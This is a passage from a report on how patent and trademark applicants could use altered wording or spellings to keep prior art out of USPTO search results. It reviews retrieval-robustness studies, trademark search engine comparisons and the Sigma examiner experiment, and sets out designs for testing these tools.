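The applicant's definition of the term should help if it is in the text the model processes. Many models cut off long passages, so a definition on page 12 may be left out. Some systems also filter patents by word matching before they compare vectors. Gao, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Patent Approval Predictions*, built a program that predicts whether the office will accept a claim as new. BM25, a word-matching method, picks the five most similar older patents, and the program compares vectors only for the claims in those five.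 If new vocabulary keeps the decisive reference out of the five, the program never compares that reference's claims.

### Experiments with altered queries

The most detailed recent test of vector search on altered wording comes from Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. They made five kinds of small change to queries from four collections of questions, and ran the results through eight models. Their measure was nDCG@10, which gives more credit the higher the right documents appear in the first ten results. If there is only one right document, it earns 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.29 in tenth and nothing below that. The drop rate is the loss as a share of the original score:

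(original score − altered score) / original score × 100%.

On MS MARCO, a collection of short web queries, one misspelt word lowered the performance of general-purpose models built on large language models by 6 to 12 percent. The performance of an older model called Contriever fell by about 42 percent. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered performance by 22 to 27 percent, and the newer models had much less of an advantage. Newer models have evidently improved more at handling misspellings than at handling synonyms.

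Some of that loss comes from poor synonyms. Li and colleagues picked them automatically, and in one query about a phone's release date, "come out" became "arriving out". A poor result on that query is hardly the search tool's fault. Query length also matters. Rephrasing the whole query caused a loss of 13 to 20 percent on MS MARCO, where queries average six words, but only about 3 percent on a collection where they average nearly 18. A patent application has thousands of words, which should soften the effect of changing one, although an applicant who renames the drum will rename it everywhere.

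*Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) reports smaller losses from four kinds of change across 12 tasks that require reasoning. A compact model called BGE kept about 98 to 99 percent of its score, but ReasonIR, a model trained for complex questions, was fragile. In Li and colleagues' test on MS MARCO, misspellings lowered the scores of two other reasoning models by about 27 percent. An office that buys a specialised model can't assume it will be as robust as the general one it came from.

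Robustness also depends on the kind of rewording. *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) compared a learned word-weighting method with vector search on medical papers. When queries became more conversational, word weighting's score fell 2.3 percent and vector search's fell 11.6 percent. When queries became semi-technical, word weighting's score fell 14.2 percent and vector search's fell 9.9 percent. A system that merged both rankings lost 7.9 percent on conversational queries and 13.6 percent on semi-technical ones, but it still scored highest on both because it started higher. A tester who reports only percentage losses could therefore recommend a tool that scores lower.

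The damage can carry over to software that uses the search results. In one test from *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), a question-answering system that relied on Contriever answered 37.6 percent of the original questions correctly. This fell to 23.0 percent when the questions had spelling errors and 17.9 percent when people reworded them.

An applicant can reword the application but not the older patents. *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (2026) tested the effect of such one-sided rewording on 194 legal test cases, using a fixed list of word substitutions. The right document stayed in the first ten results in 98 percent of cases when the substitutions changed the query and the stored documents in the same way, but in 79 percent when they changed only the query. The check on the rewrites did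 not establish that they fully preserved the meaning, so lost meaning may explain part of the gap.

### Experiments on patent text

Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch (2026) ran the closest test on patents in *FormBench*. They took passages from US patents on formulations, such as drugs, coatings and foods, and had a language model write a question that each passage answers. The search tool has to find that passage among about a million, most of them from the same branch of chemistry. Another language model rewrote 1,500 of the questions in up to three rounds, so that they shared fewer and fewer words with their passages. The table gives nDCG@10 for three of the search methods.

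| Search method | Original | One rewrite | Overlap cut to 75% or less | Overlap cut to 50% or less | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.377 | 0.294 | 0.135 | 0.085 | −77% |
| Qwen3-Embed, a vector model, as released | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.155 | 0.123 | −48% |
| Qwen3-Embed, trained further on patent passages | 0.415 | 0.372 | 0.267 | 0.216 | −48% |

Two other vector models, each with and without the extra training, lost between 43 and 52 percent. BM25 lost far more, as expected of a method that depends on exact words. But before the rewriting, BM25 beat every vector model without the extra training. If an office replaced word matching with an off-the-shelf vector model, its searches could lose less to rewording but find fewer documents when applicants write plainly.

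Venugopal and colleagues had not yet independently checked that the rewritten questions kept their meaning, so some of the loss may come from questions that had become vague. The questions are also much shorter than a patent application. A language model that avoids a passage's vocabulary will normally choose other real words, so the result is weak evidence of how software reads coined words or hyphens.

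*When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) replaced some real patent documents in the collection being searched with paraphrases, keeping the collection the same size, and nDCG@10 fell by about 7 percent. The paper treated this as a weak check. *PATENTWRITER* (2025) put typing errors, substituted words and swapped words into patent claims, but it tested whether language models could still write good abstracts from them.

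No one appears to have published an experiment that rewrites whole patent applications, confirms that the claims still cover the same things, and measures how well the search still finds a known decisive reference. No one seems to have published a similar test of the classifier that sorts applications. Tests on shorter texts allow only a guess at how coined words and hyphens affect patent search.

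### Finding applications with a known answer

To fill that gap, a tester first needs applications whose decisive reference has already been identified. *PANORAMA* (Lim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) assembles records of 8,143 US applications from 2015 to 2024, with the original claims, the first rejection, and the patents that the examiner cited against each claim. If the examiner rejected a claim as not new because of a single patent, that patent is the decisive reference for the claim. The test has to use the original claims because the applications later succeeded with revised ones.

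A language model extracted the details from the rejections. Seven patent professionals then reviewed 1,874 claims from 100 of the applications and found errors in 141. In 132 of these, the mistake concerned the legal ground for the rejection, which a tester would use to separate novelty cases from obviousness cases. It is safer to read the original rejection for every application in the test.

Gao and colleagues offer a much larger collection, with about 500,000 applications and 9.5 million claims. Its labels show whether each claim passed the novelty test, but not which document defeated a claim that failed. FormBench is ready to use for a first trial of a search tool, though its correct answers are passages that match a question, not documents that defeat a claim.

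Testers can take realistic odd terms from *PEDANTIC* (Knappich, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 14,536 claims from US patent applications on language software. Examiners had rejected half of the claims as unclear. The software that labelled the collection attributed 37 percent of the examiners' objections to an undefined term. That figure is probably too high, because a manual check of 27 objections found that the software had wrongly labelled eight of them "undefined term". The collection still contains many awkward words from real applications, which make better test material than invented ones.

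### Rewriting the applications

The tester should run each application through the tool in several versions that differ in only one respect. One version might hyphenate the drum's usual name, another might call it a "frigorotor" and define the word, and a third might use "frigorotor" without defining it. The tester has to make each change throughout the claims, abstract and specification, as an applicant would.

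The test also needs a control version, which replaces the usual name with another term that engineers in the field use, such as "revolving cylinder". If the control falls as far as the version with the invented word, the tool has a general problem with synonyms, and invented words pose no special threat.

*AI-assisted patent prior art searching* (Setchi and Spasić, 2020), a study for the UK's patent office, notes that drafters deliberately vary their wording by paraphrasing as well as swapping synonyms. The test should therefore also include versions with whole sentences reworded. The five-point scale in *ChemCLIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for searching chemical patents, can help grade these versions. It runs from 1, for text that nearly copies the source, to 5, for text that uses natural synonyms throughout, except for names and standard technical terms.

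An expert in the field then compares each version with the original, without knowing how the tool ranked either. The expert should ask whether anything would fall under the claims in one version but not in the other. A second expert should repeat the check on at least some of the pairs. Lim and colleagues' reviewers disagreed on nearly a third of the claims, even though they were only checking facts extracted from a written rejection. The tester should discard the pairs the experts disagree on and report how many there were.

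Finally, the tester runs all the versions against the same collection with the same settings. The collection should contain only documents that were public before the application's filing date. It should also leave out the application itself and its foreign counterparts, because otherwise the tool will put the application's own published text at the top of the results.

### Measuring the fall

Recall at *k* is the number of relevant documents among the first *k* results, divided by the number in the whole collection. If each application has one decisive reference, this is the share of applications for which the reference appears in the first *k* results. *FullRecall* (2025) argues that patent search has to aim for high recall because missing an important document is so harmful.

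Other measures can look good even when the search misses the reference that defeats the claim. In Setchi and Spasić's trial, three to five of the first ten results were relevant, which examiners said was better than the results from their existing tools, but a set of results like that could still lack the reference that matters.

The tester should choose *k* in advance, based on how many results examiners read. Reading 50 results at two minutes each would take an hour and 40 minutes. Suppose a tester runs 400 applications through a search tool and gets the following results, which are invented for this example.

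| | In the first 50 after rewriting | Not in the first 50 after rewriting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first 50 before | 228 | 52 | 280 |
| Not in the first 50 before | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

Recall at 50 falls from 70 percent to 60 percent. The margin of error depends on the applications that changed sides, 52 that lost their reference and 12 that gained it. For a 95 percent confidence interval, it is

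1.96 × √(52 + 12 − (52 − 12)² / 400) / 400,

or 3.8 percentage points. The fall is therefore between about 6 and 14 points. A tester who ignored the pairing and treated the two versions as separate samples would get a margin of 6.6 points.

These rates match those in the earlier example, where invented words raised the chance of a miss from 30 to 40 percent. The ten-point fall equals *d* only if examiners read exactly 50 results, recognise the reference when they see it and have no other way of finding it. If the control version loses four points, only about six of the ten are due to the word being new.

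Measuring a small effect takes many more applications. If 16 percent of applications change sides, as they do here, a margin of error of one percentage point requires about 6,100 applications. At 15 minutes per comparison, one expert would need about 1,500 hours to check the rewrites.

The tester should also report the change in rank, since a fall from 3rd to 45th would not affect recall at 50 but would matter to an examiner in a hurry. The median change is more useful than the mean, because a few references that drop to position 200,000 would distort the mean.

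The same pairs of texts can test a classifier. The tester counts how often the rewritten version gets a different main symbol or goes to a different group of examiners. The original symbol may be wrong, because the contractors who assign symbols make errors, so an expert has to decide which changes made the classification or routing worse.

### How such a test can mislead

The test uses references that examiners found, which are likely to be the easier ones to find. If an applicant's wording hid the decisive reference, the office granted the patent and the case never entered the collection. Adding patents that courts or the appeal board later cancelled over newly discovered documents would fill part of this gap. These patents are far fewer and unusually valuable, but applicants also have more to gain from gaming the screening when a patent is valuable.

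Training data can distort the result in the other direction. The USPTO trained one of its tools partly on examiners' past citations. If those included the test pairs, the model may have learned to connect the original application with its reference. Rewriting the application would break that connection, so recall would fall more than it would for a new application. To avoid this, the tester should use applications filed after the model's training ended.

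Testing a tool on a small collection makes it look better than it is. When Venugopal and colleagues increased the number of competing passages from about 23,000 to about 749,000, the score of one commercial OpenAI model fell from 0.497 to 0.235 on the same questions. Good classification results also don't show that a tool can search well. The same model sorted patent passages into seven broad fields with 80 percent accuracy, the best of the ten models tested, but scored 0.009 when it had to find the right passage among similar ones.

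A fall in recall may also be harmless. The old patent on the drum may drop to position 80 while another patent on the same kind of drum rises to position 5. Whenever the known reference drops out of the first few results, an expert should read those results and count the case as a miss only if none of them would defeat the claim.

The average over all rewrites can also understate the danger. If each invented word independently has a 10 percent chance of hiding the reference, an applicant who can try five words on a similar tool has a 41 percent chance of finding one that works. The tester should therefore write several versions of each application and report the worst result as well as the average.

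## Test trademark searches with altered spellings

A trademark is a word, logo or other sign that identifies the company behind a product. The USPTO registers trademarks as well as granting patents, and *Automating Abercrombie* (Adarsh, Ash and colleagues, 2024) reports that it received nearly 740,000 trademark applications in 2023. As with patents, an applicant's wording can keep an older record out of the examiner's search results, and in a trademark search a difference of one character can be enough to do this.

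The trademark examiner must decide, among other things, whether buyers would be likely to confuse the new mark with a registered one. Section 1207.01 of USPTO's *Trademark Manual of Examining Procedure* (2026) covers this test, which depends on the goods or services as well as the marks. A paint company and a bakery might both be able to register the same name, because few people would take them for the same business.

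A patent applicant can rename a drum without changing the machine, but a trademark applicant wants to register the word itself, so any new spelling changes it. Still, the examiner judges a mark by its likely effect on buyers. An applicant is gaming the search if they choose a new spelling to get past it and buyers would barely notice the difference, but not if they choose a different name to avoid a conflict.

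### ECOTONE and ECO-TONES

*In re Nawkaw, Inc* (Heasley, 2026) shows that a hyphen makes little legal difference between trademarks. It is a decision of the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board (TTAB), which hears appeals against refusals. Nawkaw applied to register ECOTONE for concrete and masonry coatings, but the examiner refused because another company had registered ECO-TONES for stains and coatings in 2010.

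An exact search for "ecotone" can miss the older mark because of its hyphen. If the index ignores hyphens, the search can still miss it because "ecotones" has an extra letter. Nothing in the decision suggests that Nawkaw chose its spelling to avoid a search, and the examiner found the older mark anyway.

The Board compared the marks by appearance, sound, meaning and overall commercial impression, and found them "virtually identical". It called the hyphen "insignificant", citing earlier decisions on MINI-MELTS, PIERCE-ARROW and MAG-NUM, and found that the plural made no difference either.

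Nawkaw also argued that the other company sold only wood stains, while its own coatings were for professionals working on concrete and masonry. The Board went by the wording of the registration, which covered "coatings for roofs, siding and timber" without limiting the roofs and siding to wooden ones. The goods therefore overlapped. A tester who judges conflicts between marks by what companies actually sell would have got this case wrong.

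The Nawkaw decision is typical, though it isn't binding precedent. The TTAB found that the hyphens in COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF made only a "negligible difference in appearance". In a case about GEL-SHOTZ, it gave no more weight to a hyphen combined with a "z" in place of an "s". Waltmire's *Punctuation Differences Alone Usually Do Not Distinguish Trademarks* describes a 1987 decision in which the TTAB gave the hyphen in CROSS-OVER "no legal significance". A hyphen might matter if it changed both sound and meaning, as in "resign" and "re-sign", but few hyphens do that.

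### Adding the spellings that applicants leave out

The USPTO adds alternative spellings, called pseudo-marks, to the database records of some word marks. Its *Invitation to the Public to Submit Suggestions Regarding Database Design Codes* (2004) explains that they help searchers find marks that deliberately misspell a normal English word. For example, Marks Gray's *You Will Not Secure a Trademark Registration If Likelihood of Confusion Exists* (2026) reports that the Board upheld a refusal of PYTCHBLACK because of existing registrations for PITCH BLACK. If the record for PYTCHBLACK has "pitch black" as a pseudo-mark, a search for the ordinary words can find it.

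Pseudo-marks may help less with invented names. If a company has registered FRIGOROTOR and a rival applies for PHRYGOROTOR, there is no normal English word to add as a pseudo-mark.

The 2004 notice invited anyone to suggest a pseudo-mark by email, even for a mark they did not own. People could also suggest deletions, and the office decided what to change. An applicant might exploit this by asking the office to remove the spelling that links two marks. An auditor should check who reviews these requests and whether the office keeps a record of them.

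### What the office's software does in 2026

The public now searches with Trademark Search. It replaced the Trademark Electronic Search System (TESS) in November 2023, according to Alt Legal's *When should I use phonetic equivalents, and how do they work?* (2024). USPTO's *Federal trademark searching* explains that the system's CM search option covers the mark, its pseudo-marks, and any translation or transliteration together. A user can also put a wildcard in place of unknown letters.

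For more control, users can write a regular expression, a pattern that stands for many spellings at once. A handout from the USPTO gives the pattern [ckq]a{1,2}t for the mark CAT. It matches c, k or q, followed by one or two a's and a t, which makes six spellings: cat, caat, kat, kaat, qat and qaat. Training slides from the USPTO (2024) also list six spellings, but with "ccat", "ckat" and "cqat" in place of those with a double "a". Neither list includes "catt". The software searches only for spellings the user thought to include, so a tester should record the pattern as well as the results.

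Ordinary words can also sound alike but be spelled differently. In an example from Alt Legal, a client wants the mark FOR SON for baseball hats. An exact search could easily miss an earlier FOUR SUN mark for T-shirts, which an examiner would cite against the application.

These public guides don't show what examiners' software does in 2026, or whether staff or a program assigns the pseudo-marks. In 2004, examiners searched the database through an internal system called X-Search. In 2020, the office was developing AI tools to identify grounds for refusal and looking into image search. Testing the public system therefore can't replace testing the examiners' tools until the office confirms that both work the same way.

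Adarsh and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a mark is distinctive enough to register without further evidence, and it agreed with the office about 86 percent of the time. They propose it as an aid for examiners and don't present it as a tool the office already uses. It also doesn't judge whether two marks are confusingly similar. Altered spellings would still be worth testing on it, because the model learns that made-up words such as "Xerox" are distinctive and might overrate the distinctiveness of KWIKDRI as a name for paint.

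### Comparing five search engines

*Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence, and the Role of the Private Sector* (Katyal and Kesari, 2020) reports the main experiment on trademark search. It tested how well search engines warn an applicant about a mark that would block registration. This experiment is separate from the Maryland and Harvard patent study of the same year.

They first considered creating conflicts by swapping letters in registered marks, but rejected the idea because applicants do not usually invent names that way. Instead they collected marks that the USPTO had recently refused for likelihood of confusion. In 2019 and 2020, they used scripts to run 115 of these marks through TESS and four private search engines. The experiment therefore did not test deliberate spelling changes.

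For each search, they looked for the "killer marks", the registered marks that the office had cited in its refusal. They reported each engine's recall, the share of all killer marks across the searches that it found, and its precision, the share of its results that were killer marks.

| Search engine | Recall | Precision | Results per killer mark found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrademarkNow | 69.1% | 6.3% | 16 |
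| Markify | 61.0% | 0.7% | 145 |
| Corsearch | 37.0% | 2.8% | 36 |
| TESS | 14.6% | 0.7% | 153 |
| Trademarkia (free version) | 10.6% | 4.9% | 21 |

TrademarkNow did best on both measures. Markify found nearly as many killer marks but returned about 27,000 results in total, about 235 per search. Most of the killer marks that Markify and TrademarkNow found were in the first 50 results, so a user could stop there without missing much.

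Katyal and Kesari conclude that every private engine had higher recall than TESS, but their figures show that Trademarkia's was lower. The recall figures are all consistent with a total of 246 killer marks, of which TESS found 36 and Trademarkia 26. That gap of ten could easily be chance, but TrademarkNow found 170, and its lead over TESS is too large to be chance.

Some of the other figures for Trademarkia are inconsistent. Its recall and precision imply about 530 results in total, but elsewhere the article gives about 8,000. The article also reports that Trademarkia's recall levels off at around 20 percent when the results list is limited in length, which is impossible if the full list reaches only 10.6 percent. Anyone relying on the Trademarkia figures should first rerun the code, which Katyal and Kesari offer on request.

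The private engines also look less impressive when judged by how many searches turned up at least one killer mark. Katyal and Kesari found that most engines did this in fewer than half of their searches, and that TESS did about as well as most of the others. Some refusals cited several marks, so an engine can raise its recall by finding many of them in a few searches. This count is arguably more useful to an applicant than recall, because one killer mark is enough to lose the application.

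Markify funded the research. Katyal and Kesari disclose the grant and say they had complete freedom over the study, and the results do not obviously favor the company, which came second on recall and close to last on precision. A more serious problem is that the engines may have been trained on the correct answers. Markify built its algorithm from more than 8,000 cases in which officials had found two marks confusingly similar, and Katyal and Kesari did not know whether any engine's training data included their test marks.

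Different tests can produce very different scores. Katyal and Kesari cite Anna Ronkainen's 2013 study of 30,000 trademark conflicts on the TrademarkNow platform, which reported recall of about 95 percent and precision of about 80 percent. A buyer who saw only one of these studies could judge the same company's technology very differently from a buyer who saw only the other.

The comparison with TESS is also weak evidence of how well examiners search. The sample includes only killer marks that examiners had already found, and a trained searcher would try several spellings instead of entering the mark once. The USPTO has replaced TESS, so the TESS row in the table now describes a retired system.

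### Whether registration is an adversarial problem

Katyal and Kesari expect trademark registration to become what they call an adversarial machine-learning problem. Search companies train their tools on the trademark office's past decisions, and applicants change the names they apply for based on the tools' advice. The office adjusts its software and procedures in response, and the companies then retrain their tools on its new decisions. Katyal and Kesari think this cycle could improve trademarks by gradually removing the easy cases.

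They use "adversarial" more broadly than this report's definition of an adversarial example. Their cycle only requires the data to change in response to someone's actions, even if nobody is trying to fool the software. An applicant who drops a name because Markify rates it risky is part of the cycle without gaming anything.

Their experiment can't show that the cycle exists, because it covers only 115 refused marks at one point in time. It doesn't record which applicants used a search engine, whether they changed a name as a result, or whether the office changed anything in response. The data do support one premise, that engines differ enough that an applicant's choice of engine affects which conflicts they see. Katyal and Kesari present the rest as a theoretical model and call for direct study of it.

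A change in the names people apply for would not settle the question either. Adarsh and colleagues cite research on how many common English words companies have already registered. If the good words are taken, applicants will turn to odd spellings whether or not they use AI.

A better test could use a change in 2017, when LegalZoom, which files trademark applications for small businesses, began using Markify's search. A researcher could compare how the refusal rate changed after that for LegalZoom's clients and for similar applicants who used other services. If the rate fell only for LegalZoom's clients, that would suggest the search changed what people filed. The researcher would need the office's internal records to find out whether it then responded.

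Trademark applicants also have less reason to hide a conflict than patent applicants do. After an examiner approves a mark, the office publishes it, and competitors can oppose it before registration. Several search companies sell alerts that tell owners about similar new marks. Most applicants who pay for a search presumably want to find any conflict before they print packaging.

### Testing altered spellings directly

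Katyal and Kesari reasonably avoided made-up spellings because they wanted to know how well the engines serve ordinary applicants, but someone testing for gaming needs those spellings. The tester can take registered marks, alter each one in several ways, and check whether a search for each altered version still returns the original near the top.

All the versions of ECO-TONES below are invented except ECOTONE. The table compares them by two common measures that Katyal and Kesari also used. Edit distance counts the characters you would have to add, remove or replace to restore the original. Soundex is a simple code for how a word sounds. It keeps the first letter and turns the next few consonants into digits.

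| Version | Edit distance from ECO-TONES | Soundex code |
|---|---|---|
| ECO-TONES | 0 | E235 |
| ECOTONES | 1 | E235 |
| ECOTONE | 2 | E235 |
| EKOTONZ | 4 | E235 |
| AECOTONES | 2 | A235 |
| ECHOSTONE | 3 | E223 |

ECHOSTONE is the control, a name that buyers would probably tell apart from ECO-TONES. By edit distance it is closer to ECO-TONES than EKOTONZ is, although EKOTONZ sounds almost the same as ECO-TONES. Soundex correctly matches EKOTONZ to ECO-TONES and separates ECHOSTONE, but it misses AECOTONES because the first letter has changed, as it would miss KAT for CAT. A test that relies on either measure to decide which marks conflict will count some correct results as errors.

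Trademark attorneys should make that decision instead, without seeing the search results. They need to see the descriptions of the goods as well as the marks. The tester can also include pairs the Board has already ruled on, such as PYTCHBLACK and PITCH BLACK.

The tester should then report recall separately for hyphens, plurals, respellings and sound-alikes, because a single average could hide that an engine finds every hyphenated version but misses most of the respelled ones. The tester should also run each search twice, once as typed and once with the pattern a trained examiner would use. If only the pattern finds the original, the office may need better training or default settings more than a new search engine.

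### False evidence that a mark is in use

Some applicants lie about whether they are selling anything under the mark. An application based on existing use must give the date the use began and include evidence, such as a photograph of the product with its label. An applicant who knowingly submits a doctored photograph is committing fraud. An altered spelling, by contrast, is visible in the application, and the examiner can judge it once the search has found the older mark.

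Better spelling matching won't reveal a fake photograph. To find one, the office has to examine the image, check whether the shop shown exists, or look for the same picture in other applications. A tester should keep these cases out of the spelling results, because a search engine that retrieves the right older mark has worked correctly even if the applicant's evidence is false.

Fraud can still make the search less useful. In a document about false information in a group of applications, the USPTO points out that applicants rely on the register when they choose a mark, and that inaccurate entries cause them needless cost. A business may give up a good name because of a registered mark that nobody has ever used.

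## Test the software together with the people who use it

A ranking test shows where a search tool places the decisive reference, but the examiner's work also affects the outcome. An examiner can find the reference after a poor search by trying other words, or overlook it even when the tool ranks it highly. To measure the chance that the reference will be missed, a tester has to give altered applications to examiners as well as to the software.

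The closest thing to such a test is the Maryland and Harvard study, Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal's *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities* (2020). They had 221 business students search for prior art, some with a USPTO tool called Sigma and some with Boolean search. They also analysed how patent vocabulary changes and which keywords examiners use.

### Input incompleteness

A search tool could have excellent training data and still miss the decisive reference because the application entered into it lacks the words that would lead to that reference. This error comes from incomplete input, whereas people usually trace a learned system's errors to its training data. *Machine Learning Has a Flaw. It's Gullible* (Maryland Smith Research, 2020), an article from the Maryland business school, gives the example of an Amazon hiring algorithm that showed gender and racial bias.

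The software has the same difficulty whether an applicant renamed the drum on purpose or just learned a different word for it, so evidence of input incompleteness is not evidence of gaming.

Choudhury and colleagues expected two kinds of skill to help. The first, domain expertise, is knowledge of the technical field. An examiner who has spent years on ice-cream machines will suspect that a "carriage" full of brine is a drum and search for drums. The second, vintage-specific skill, is familiarity with a particular generation of technology, in this case the search software.

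### How Sigma expands a query

Query expansion means adding synonyms and related words to a search. Krishna, Jin and colleagues (2019), who worked at the USPTO, call it a critical part of keyword searching. In *Query Expansion for Patent Searching using Word Embedding and Professional Crowdsourcing*, they compared automated expansion with terms chosen by experts.

An older USPTO tool called PLUS picked a few keywords from the application and returned the documents that matched them most closely, without expanding the query in this way. An applicant who chose those keywords largely controlled the search.

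Sigma also started from the application, but the examiner could adjust the search. Suppose the applicant has called the drum a "carriage". The examiner enters the whole application and chooses how many words to use, from 25 to 500. Sigma picks out the most distinctive ones by TF-IDF and displays them as a word cloud. "Carriage" would probably be prominent, but the examiner can delete it and enter "drum" as a synonym, then use sliders to give the claims more weight than the title, abstract or description.

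Sigma could also add synonyms automatically from WordNet, a database of general English that groups words by meaning. But WordNet has no synonyms for "frigorotor", and adding those it lists for "carriage", such as "coach", would take the search even further from ice-cream makers. A useful expansion therefore depended on what the examiner knew.

Icons beside each result showed whether it shared a classification, a cited document or an art unit with the application. The icons didn't depend directly on shared wording, so they could draw attention to a document that used different terms, but only if Sigma had already retrieved it.

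In an early trial, Sigma's developers compared several settings on 100,500 patent documents, using eight searches for which specialists had picked the best references. One setting did best on average, but none did best in every field. The user therefore had to choose the settings as well as the search terms.

Choudhury and colleagues treat Sigma as machine learning. Its developers described it in 2016 as mostly weighted word matching, with some language software to identify parts of speech, and learning from examiners' choices was still a plan. The version in the experiment may have done more, but the results are still a weak guide to the vector search tools that came later. IPWatchdog's *Design Patent Search Tool is Latest AI Feature for Examiners* (2025) dates the first limited release of "More Like This" to March 2020, five months before the study appeared in the *Strategic Management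 Journal*, and Similarity Search came two years after that.

### The experiment

The 221 participants were MBA students who acted as patent examiners. They all worked on the same five-claim application, which the USPTO had rejected in 2010. Choudhury and colleagues randomly assigned each student to Sigma or Boolean search, and gave half of them advice from a senior examiner. The researchers already knew which earlier patent was the decisive reference, or "silver bullet", so they could check which students cited it.

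Students suit this design because few of them know the technical field, so the advice can stand in for domain expertise. Any difference between the half who receive advice and the half who don't shows what that expertise adds.

Sigma users who received no advice cited patents with an average textual similarity to the application of about 0.25, but the decisive reference had a similarity of only 0.09. None of the students without advice found that reference with either tool.

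Of the 110 students with advice, 12 percent found it, or about 13 people. Who they were depended on both the tool and whether they had a computing degree:

| | Sigma | Boolean search |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | Nobody | Nobody |
| Advice and a computing degree | Some | Nobody |
| Advice and no computing degree | Nobody | Some |

Students who used Sigma were 11.7 percentage points less likely to cite the decisive reference than those who used Boolean search (*p* = 0.087).

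The evidence that advice helped is strong. If advice made no difference, the chance that all 13 successful students would be in the advised half is less than 1 in 10,000. The size of the effect is less certain. Thirteen successes among 110 advised students are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 19 percent, and none among the 111 unadvised students with a rate of up to about 3 percent.

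Of the 110 students who had expert advice, 97 still missed the document. An office that adopted such advice because of this experiment would have to expect many misses.

The evidence for a difference between the tools is much weaker. If the tools were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 9 times in 100 (*p* = 0.087). The corresponding 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 25 points worse for Sigma to about 2 points better. If the gap refers to students with advice, and they were evenly split between the tools, about 3 Sigma users succeeded, compared with about 10 Boolean users.

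The pattern for computing degrees is therefore based on a handful of people. Choudhury and colleagues take it as evidence of vintage-specific skill, and it's plausible that computing graduates coped better with Sigma's clouds and sliders. But that doesn't explain why computing graduates with advice failed completely at Boolean search. Researchers also can't assign degrees at random, so the computing graduates may have differed from the other students in work experience or patience with software.

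### New words and examiners' keywords

The study's first observational analysis followed the vocabulary of 949 patents in a single subclass. After 15 years, about 80 percent of new patents still contained at least one word that no earlier patent in the subclass had used. A tool trained on patents from the first ten years would keep receiving patents with words missing from its training data.

A patent can easily contain one new word, though. A patent with 1,000 different words has an 80 percent chance of including a new one even if only about 1 word in 620 is new. The name of a new material or a spelling mistake would be enough. The figure shows that a search tool needs regular updating, but most of the new words may have no effect on which documents it finds, and the count doesn't show whether an applicant used a new word to describe an invention or to evade the search.

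The second analysis used 11,050 records of searches by working examiners rather than students. More experienced examiners used more outside keywords, which are search terms that don't appear in the application. This fits the idea that experts supply what the applicant left out.

This correlation doesn't show that experience taught examiners the habit. Examiners who search well may be more likely to stay at the patent office, and senior examiners may receive harder applications that need more keywords. A long list of outside keywords is only useful if one of them retrieves the right document. A better measure would be the share of decisive references that examiners found through an outside keyword and would have missed without it.

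### What the experiment did not vary

Choudhury and colleagues varied the tool and the advice, but every student saw the same text. Because there was no honest version to compare with a gamed one, the experiment can't show how much an applicant gains by changing the wording, for example by adding or removing a hyphen.

They picked this application because its decisive reference used different words from the application. That is a sensible way to show how a search based on similar text can fail, but it biases the test against such a search. Sigma might well have done better than Boolean search on an application whose decisive reference used the same terms. One application also can't show how common the problem is, however many students work on it.

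Suppose that in 90 percent of applications Sigma finds a decisive reference 10 points more often than Boolean search, and in the other 10 percent it finds one 12 points less often. Overall, Sigma would find one 7.8 points more often (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12). An office would want to keep the tool and add a safeguard for the difficult tenth, but an experiment confined to that tenth would suggest dropping it. These shares are invented, and the real ones can't be estimated from the study.

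### How the press described the study

The study by Choudhury and colleagues did not find that training software to spot incomplete or inconsistent applications is "practically impossible", although Route Fifty's *Algorithms can be gamed, but experienced humans can help* reports that the researchers "found" this. The study includes no test in which Sigma was trained on manipulated applications and still failed.

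Maryland Smith Research quotes the original sentence, which is about a different task. According to that sentence, software could in theory keep learning to correct for manipulation, but applicants can keep changing how they write, which makes it "practically impossible to adversarially train an ML algorithm to correct for this behavior". Adversarial training means training a system on manipulated examples so that it learns to handle them. Correcting for odd wording also differs from spotting an incomplete application, since a tool might flag "frigorotor" as strange without identifying it as a drum.

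The argument has some force, because applicants can easily use a new word. But such training can still help, since even a partial fix reduces what applicants gain from odd wording. Applicants also can't add new matter to the description after the filing date, while the office can search with a newer model a year or two later, so they would have to fool a tool that doesn't exist when they file.

Route Fifty also describes vintage-specific skill as long experience using machine learning, but in the experiment it meant a computing degree. A manager relying on the article might look for staff who have used AI search for years, and the study has no data on such people.

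The Maryland article qualifies its headline by repeating the researchers' caution that the gap between groups could grow or shrink as people gain practice. But it introduces the study by explaining that the law lets applicants create hyphenated words, so a reader could easily think the experiment tested such words.

### Designing a test that varies the wording

A better experiment would test all eight combinations of two wordings of the application, two search tools and two levels of searcher expertise. Each application would come in a plain version and an altered one, and experts would first confirm that both claim the same thing. Participants would use either Boolean search or the office's current vector tool. Half would be examiners who work in the field, and half would be examiners from other fields.

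The participants should be examiners because they already know how to search and what counts as a reason to reject a claim. If the experiment also tests advice, the senior examiner who writes it should not have seen the decisive reference. Otherwise the advice may contain a word from that document, and the experiment would measure the effect of a hint. The comparison group should get general advice of the same length, since any advice might make people try harder.

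The test needs several dozen applications, including some for which no decisive reference is known. Otherwise, a participant who rejects everything would appear to be very good at searching. Some participants could also receive 150 irrelevant references with the application, to show how much padding reduces the time people spend searching.

The tester should record each query, the results it returned and the documents the participant opened. Suppose the decisive reference appears in the results for 60 percent of searches, and participants recognise it in 70 percent of those. They then find it in 42 percent of all searches (0.6 × 0.7). Better ranking could raise the first figure, but a new search tool might not improve the second, which depends on participants' time and knowledge of the field.

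How many people the test needs depends on the size of the difference it should detect. If shares *a* and *b* of two groups find the reference, the number of people needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)².

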